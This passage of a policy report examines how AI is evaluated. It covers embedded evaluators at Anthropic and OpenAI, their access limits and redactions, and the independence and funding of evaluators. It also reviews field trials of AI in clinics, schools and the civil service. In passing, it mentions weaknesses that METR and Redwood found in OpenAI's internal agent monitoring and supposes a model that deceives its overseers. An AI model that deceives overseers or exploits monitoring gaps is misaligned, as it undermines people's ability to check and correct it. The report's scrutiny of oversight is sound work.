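| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
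| Disputes | METR can disclose redactions that affect its findings | Transluce can go to executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it | Disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff |

METR would also like to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions an earlier three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

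Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluator's. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are its main audience, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will work with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's tests. They can ask for more as they go, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

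Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, which works against the reason for placing evaluators inside the company. If that model deceived its overseers, Transluce could not tell the public, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself before reporting it. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI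 some control over some of the most useful evidence an evaluator can get by working inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, but he credits the company for voluntarily choosing credible partners. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The best defence of the pilot is that it is only a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

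### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, so most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

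METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

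Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

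Readers can see from the published figures how much the answer changes with METR's choice of method, but they cannot tell whether the hidden evidence points to a figure nearer 1.3 or nearer 3. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

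The assessment also left out METR's planned check of how Anthropic split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, because Anthropic withdrew the check partway through. In September the company had listed this split among the things that embedded evaluators would monitor. The withdrawal shows that the company still controlled what the evaluators examined. It is not evidence of a bad result, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the split.

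METR's access revealed one thing that the public could not have found out alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain it was.

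### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to him on 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White repeated that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

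Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reason is a strong one for not publishing the report, because rivals would read it, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a few people who must keep it secret. The report could still leak, and members of Parliament might struggle to interpret data that puzzled METR's specialists. Anthropic could reduce both risks by letting a few technical advisers read the report in a secure room.

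### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

Evaluators had anticipated many of these problems. On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms for METR or the other assessors, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators, such as Transluce's chief executive. They asked for five things:

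1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access, terms and findings. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should have only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
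4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Neither company's published terms meet all five.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
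| Independence | Partly: no fee, but free use of models and close social ties | Partly: Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations | Partly: other evaluators have less access | Mostly: four organisations, but each has a different topic |
| Openness | Partly: METR disclosed its terms, but Anthropic removed key evidence | Partly: Transluce can publish its terms, but not results on internal-only models |
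| Protection from retaliation | Partly: METR has other funding, but could lose access | Partly: Transluce does not need OpenAI's money, but does need its permission |
| Access like a senior employee's | Mostly | No |

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's redactions met the third condition. The signatories would let a company protect its intellectual property, which includes details of how it improves its training. But they also wanted companies to help evaluators publish their evidence, and this exception covered most of the evidence that mattered. Limiting the reasons for redaction also does little if the company alone decides when they apply.

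The signatories also mention AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR's May report on four companies was one of the first to use it. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. This will help readers compare the pilot with other evaluations, although an evaluator may be unable to improve the poor conditions it documents.

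### Friends, free tokens and a revocable pass

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in mid-September soon after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The objections concern METR itself as much as the terms it works under.

The first objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

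METR's conduct is a partial answer. It criticised Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees in May, and in November it told readers how much evidence the company had removed. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make bias easier to spot, but an outside review would be more convincing than METR's own account. Such job offers are likely to recur, because AI companies often want to hire the people best able to evaluate them.

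Gyges also doubts that METR is financially independent, because AI companies give it free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use of their models. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so some free use is hard to avoid. But METR says it also uses the companies' tokens for research and engineering, which would otherwise cost it money.

The argument about donations is weaker. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even if that total included the $10 million, the RAND money was only about a seventh of it.

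The objection about staffing is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took 2.5 people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, to cover one question at one company. Anthropic is trying to add capacity through Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, which raises a new question about independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

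Gyges points out that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. That would be embarrassing after such a public promise, and more so as the arrangement becomes more prominent. But the company has quieter options, such as dropping a planned check or redacting more of the next report. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How far the bank comparison goes

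Amodei's essay cited the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, bases examiners at the largest of them. Their daily work resembles that of METR's team, since both groups spend months in one institution, learn how it operates and see problems before they become public.

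Bank examiners have much more power than METR. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. A bank could not drop a subject halfway through an examination, as Anthropic did with its computing power. If METR found that Anthropic was running a dangerous model without adequate monitoring, it could warn the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but it could not order anyone to turn the model off.

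Legal powers would not remove the problem of social ties. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. These government examiners had secure jobs and legal powers, but they still found it hard to challenge people they worked with every day.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR can publish its findings. Bank examiners don't need publicity because their agency can force a bank to act. METR depends on publicity to put pressure on a company, so it loses much more when the company removes METR's evidence.

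## Checking what AI does in clinics, schools and public services

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can learn a lot about its models and how it controls them. But a hospital or school that buys a product built on one of those models also needs to know whether its patients or pupils do better with the product, and nobody can find that out from inside the company.

Developers test their models on medical and school work. OpenAI's HealthBench uses about 5,000 test questions from some 250 doctors. In the Center for Global Development's *Evaluating AI* (2025), a panel discussion, an OpenAI engineer said that this benchmark tests accuracy but does not show whether people will adopt a model or whether their health will improve. He expected AI companies to keep concentrating on smarter models, and thought organisations that know health care or education were better placed to study adoption and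 outcomes.

A model can answer every test question correctly and still not help a patient. The test supplies a full description of the illness, but a busy nurse may leave out a crucial symptom. The advice may reach her after she has sent the patient to the pharmacy, or she may ignore it because the last three warnings were false. Even if she follows it, the patient may not be able to afford the recommended drug.

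Frequent use doesn't show that a tool helps people either. A pupil may open a chatbot every day because it does the homework. Low use is informative, because a tool that nobody opens cannot help anyone. But J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that data on engagement and technical performance alone cannot show whether a product improves learning, health or income.

### Epic's sepsis alert

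Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute. It also raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays, or roughly 6,900. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false.

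A common measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's model reached 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model caught only 7 per cent of the patients whose sepsis the doctors had missed.

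Epic's calculations were correct, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers argued in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that these codes were too imprecise to matter to patients. The model also based its predictions partly on antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards makes the model look accurate but gives the doctor no new information. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found this timing problem.

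Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

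That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves staff with many false alarms. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

Epic might have improved its model without the outside studies, though the changes closely match the criticisms. Hospitals were slow to benefit. In August 2025 Epic said 95 health organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. The studies tested only the model's predictions. An impact evaluation is needed to find out whether the alerts save lives, because that depends on how staff respond to them.

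### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice. The officer must read a red warning before continuing. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it, so the tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the officer completes it.

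*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, Time magazine ran the story and it felt like a turning point for the field.

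Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study. Its main measure was the errors reviewers found in clinicians' notes, which the tool also prompts clinicians to improve. A clinician who asked about a cough but forgot to write it down could be marked the same as one who never asked. The largest fall, of 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, where good notes are hardest to separate from good care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the tool group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

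*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Callers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and six family doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received the wrong prescription.

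Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the tool group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group but 401 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice.

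The notes were again better with the tool, but the benefit may have been lost when officers did not fully follow its advice. The doctors judged the advice in 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the tool group.

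A tool can help individual patients without changing the average outcome. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Such cases are too rare to detect in a trial of this size. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two of its authors, who had also led the earlier study, hold stock options in Penda. Those interests had little chance to affect the main result, because the people judging the outcomes did not know which group each patient was in. They may matter more for how people present the result. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is accurate, but readers have to read past it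 to learn that patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so Penda could have kept using it without any trial.

### AI tutoring in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors in a Turkish high school. One group of pupils practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a second used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group that practised without it. The practice results come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and the exam results come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review that counts 839 pupils in the trial.

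| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | −0.19 |
| Tutor version | 127% more | −0.01 |

Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. They had relied on it too much and learned less, despite their strong practice results. The tutor version avoided nearly all of this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils without AI, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A company that published only the practice results could have advertised both products as successful.

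Later research found the same problem outside an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers compared problems that were easier to hand to a chatbot with ones that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

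Other products have done better. Google and the maths platform Eedi ran a small trial of their own teaching model with 165 pupils in five British schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that pupils using the model solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found AI as good as expert human tutors at preparing people for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, and one model cost 918 times less per percentage point gained. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large field trial, students learned more when AI chose the order of their practice problems than when they followed a fixed order that experts had helped design.

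These results do not contradict the Turkish trial, because pupils do different work with each product. "AI tutoring" can mean a chatbot that does the homework or software that picks the next question, so a head teacher needs evidence about the particular product on offer.

### Copilot in the British civil service

In the last three months of 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel, with 20,000 civil servants. Staff who answered a survey thought it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

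The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months, and supplemented its survey with diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Most users were satisfied. In the observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and somewhat better than colleagues without it, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had made staff more productive, but productivity was not the main subject of its evaluation and only a few people did the observed tasks.

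Both findings could be correct. Someone who drafts a report 26 minutes sooner may spend the time checking it for invented facts or writing unnecessary emails. People are also poor judges of time they did not spend, and people who like a tool may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. But if 20,000 people each saved 26 minutes a day, they would free about 8,700 hours daily, the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. A gain of that size should show up in shorter backlogs or lower costs. A department could test for it by assigning licences at random and counting, for example, how many letters from the public each team answers and how many replies need correcting.

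### Four levels of evaluation

In 2025 the Agency Fund, a non-profit that funds and helps build social programmes, worked with the Center for Global Development and J-PAL to propose organising such checks into four levels: the model, the product, the user and the impact. The table applies these levels to a chatbot that advises farmers, and lists the minimum that the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends at each level.

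| Level | Question for the farming chatbot | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it give correct, safe advice about pests, even when someone tries to trick it? | 30 to 50 test cases, expert review and a pass mark |
| Product | Do farmers try it and come back? | Counts of first and repeated use, and tests of improvements |
| User | Do farmers recognise pests better and change how they spray? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey and a warning sign of harm |
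| Impact | Do farmers with the chatbot harvest more than similar farmers without it? | A large enough comparison, few product versions and data on costs |

If harvests do not improve, a team that has checked all four levels can probably find out why. The advice may have been wrong, farmers may have stopped asking for it, or they may have understood it but had no money for pesticide. A team that measured only harvests could not tell these causes apart. Checking the levels in order also saves money, because the team can test a chatbot for a week and reject it if it recommends a dangerous dose, before paying for a harvest survey.

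The Center for Global Development brought together 30 experts to turn the framework into the playbook, which came out in April 2026. The experts added the minimum checks and specified who should carry out each. They also told evaluators to test one frozen version of a product, or at most a few, and to record which version each person used.

The playbook is mainly for people who build AI products, and it gives them a lot of control over evaluation. Engineers lead the first level, product managers the second and user researchers the third. The product's owners help choose the pass mark. Outsiders should "ideally" be involved in the impact evaluation, but not in the other levels. This makes sense while a team is developing a product, but a ministry deciding whether to buy it should treat the results of the first three levels as deployer claims until someone independent has checked them.

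### Project AI Evidence and its funders

J-PAL created Project AI Evidence to fund trials of AI products by outside researchers. The first eight studies include one of a Kenyan tool that helps teachers adapt their lessons and one of a tool that helps careers advisers spot overlooked skills. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025), a call for further proposals, offers up to $200,000 for a full trial and up to $75,000 for a pilot. Applicants must belong to J-PAL's network or be invited to apply.

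MIT's *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* lists the initiative's funders, including Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the Canadian and British governments, and the charity Community Jameel. Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power and AI models, supports the initiative through a "collaboration agreement". Google and Amazon both stand to gain if trials find that AI helps people.

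The project's rules make it hard to hide disappointing trial results. Researchers must register a full trial within three months of its start. Within a year of the grant's end, they must give J-PAL a report with preliminary results, which J-PAL publishes. They must also release their data and report what the programme cost. But a detailed plan for analysing the data is optional, so researchers could still choose which results to emphasise. Pilots are exempt from registration and from the public report, although a failed pilot may be the most useful warning for other organisations.

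The call has no rule about conflicts of interest among funders. It does not bar researchers from using the money to test a funder's product, or say whether funders help choose studies. This could easily become a practical problem. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* page lists a trial, funded by a different J-PAL programme, of Google's flood forecasts in India. The page also discloses that J-PAL's executive director, Iqbal Dhaliwal, sits on the board of Rocket Learning, an Indian education charity that uses AI. Dhaliwal is one of the project's three chairs and will work on two of its first-round studies.

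None of this shows that anyone has influenced a result, and J-PAL's researchers have reputations to protect. Cochrane's ban on money from interested companies is much stricter. J-PAL could come close to it by paying for trials of Google or Amazon products only with its government and charitable money, and by publishing its agreements with both companies.

### When the product changes during the trial

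Some people in the development field think randomised trials are too slow for AI. A trial can take two years or more from planning to publication, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) examined 741 AI-related studies in the American Economic Association's register. Researchers planned to take 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. The problem is growing, because AI now features in almost one in five newly registered trials, up from one in thirty less than four years ago.

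Slow publication causes part of the delay. Penda's trial enrolled its patients in less than three months, but the results appeared about a year after the last patient joined. Researchers at the Center for Global Development suggest a public register for posting results before writing a paper. Trials can also be short. In Sierra Leone, an eight-week trial with more than 1,700 pupils found that an AI maths programme raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations.

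IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle of evaluations. IDinsight, which evaluates programmes for governments and charities, would first wait until the product is stable, then compare its users with people who do not have it. Each new version would then go to randomly chosen users while the rest kept the old one, in what technology companies call an A/B test. If outcomes such as harvests or exam results take too long to measure, the team can use an earlier sign of success that the first trial has shown to be reliable. Once the product, its users or the alternatives have changed enough, the team would run another full trial.

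Suppose the first trial finds that an AI tutor raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and an A/B test finds that a new version adds 0.03. The new version's effect should then be about 0.13. But if pupils without the tutor have meanwhile started using a free chatbot that raises their scores by 0.08, the new version's advantage over the chatbot is only 0.05. The A/B test cannot detect this because everyone in it has the tutor. IDinsight acknowledges the problem and says the original estimate becomes less trustworthy over time.

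Relying on early signs of success is riskier still. A team in Turkey that used results on practice problems as its early sign would have chosen the ordinary chatbot over no AI, and would have harmed its pupils. It is therefore essential, as IDinsight requires, that a full trial first confirm that the early sign predicts the final outcome. A major redesign could break that link again.

The cycle suits products that change gradually, but somebody has to decide when a new trial is due, and a company with one good result has an incentive to delay it. A buyer could specify in the contract what triggers a new trial, such as a change of the underlying model or a move to younger pupils. Governments also need to monitor the products between trials. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) suggests, for instance, tracking how often staff override the system.

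Some findings also remain true after the model is replaced. Pupils who copy answers will miss out on practice however good the chatbot is. Penda's result may go out of date sooner, because a newer model might give better advice, but clinical officers would still need convincing to follow it.

### A What Works centre for public sector AI

Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, proposes adding a centre for AI to Britain's What Works Network in *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (2025). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had just complained that the government had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from its AI pilots. The centre would review evidence, help officials evaluate new tools and keep a record of what departments had tried. It would start from a problem, such as benefit fraud, and compare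 AI with other ways of tackling it.

The Copilot trials support the idea of such a centre. Two parts of the same government tested the same product in the same months with different methods, and neither could say how much more work staff got done. A centre could have agreed a common measure with them and arranged for licences to be given out by lottery. It would also fill a gap, since NICE and the Education Endowment Foundation can judge products for hospitals and schools, but no existing centre specialises in software for office work.

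But a centre that mainly reviewed evidence would have little to review. Parker points out that NICE can draw on hundreds of thousands of studies, while good trials of AI in government are rare. The new centre would need money to run its own trials, as the Education Endowment Foundation does, and enough to avoid the fate of the wellbeing centre. It would also need departments to take part, which the Treasury could make a condition of their funding.

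Parker leaves open how independent the centre should be. IDinsight warns that an independent evaluator that merely repeats a supplier's claims is worse than none, because it gives officials false confidence. The government has promised large savings from AI, so ministers might also welcome flattering figures. The proposal is worth adopting if the centre can pay for trials and publish the results without ministers' approval. Otherwise it would probably spend much of its time summarising surveys like the one that produced the 26-minute figure.

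## Who should authorise and pay AI evaluators

The government would fund and authorise the centre that Parker proposes. AI evaluators have more options. A government could employ them, or license private firms for developers to hire. Charities could do the work with donors' money. Or developers could pay into a common fund that assigns an evaluator to each of them. The choice matters most when a finding is unwelcome, because it determines who can dismiss the evaluator.

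### A government institute

Supporters of a government institute point out that it would have few companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to a plan for private assessors, counts roughly five leading labs. It suggests that with so few labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Government staff can also use classified knowledge to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

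Other supporters care more about authority. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The signatories thought voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They did not specify who should employ the auditors.

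An institute needs enough staff to keep up with the companies. If the law bans a release until the institute has tested the model, a shortage of testers either delays every release or leads to rushed tests. A new president or Congress can also cut the institute's budget, as happened to several earlier evidence bodies. And a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may prefer to keep a bad result quiet.

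### Verifiers that developers hire

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. For instance, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer for the damage.

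Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Companies update their models almost weekly, so he wants certification to cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. He also thinks nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI, and competing bodies could try different methods. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would have to compete with existing law.

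Competition could also lower standards. A developer gets the same legal protection from a strict body as from a lenient one, so it has a reason to choose the lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, also wants verifiers to compete and the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing uses specialists' expertise and leaves the Commerce Department to set the criteria. Ball was a fellow at both organisations when he wrote his proposal.

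The threat of losing a licence works poorly if failures are rare. Suppose a careless verifier lets a developer run a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. After five years, the chance that a disaster has exposed the verifier is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). The government would need to check the verifier's work directly, before a disaster occurs.

### Charities that refuse developers' money

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI studies how to audit AI companies and wants every leading developer to undergo outside audits. Fortune reported at the time that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years.

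AVERI does not take money from the leading developers. It has accepted gifts from their current and former employees, though not from executives. METR says it cannot accept gifts from these companies' employees. An employee who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in what an auditor finds. But an employee's gift is usually a small part of a charity's income, so losing it would matter much less than losing a contract with the company.

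Donors can pay for this work before any legislature has acted. The $71 million committed to METR suggests donors can support far more than AVERI's initial budget. But some large donors have invested in AI companies, and any donor can lose interest. A donor-funded evaluator also still depends on developers for access.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Under a pooled fund, developers would no longer choose or pay their evaluators. The best evidence on such a change comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial there with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). 3ie helped to pay for the trial.

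Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system that the trial studied, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

Audit teams had to be requalified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

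The researchers included all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly put half of them under a new system. It made four changes:

- A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat.
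- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the agency also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system. It found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings there falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many reported figures were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

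About 6 per cent of readings were false under the new system, 23 percentage points lower than under the old one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the difference was not simply due to the lottery giving those plants better auditors.

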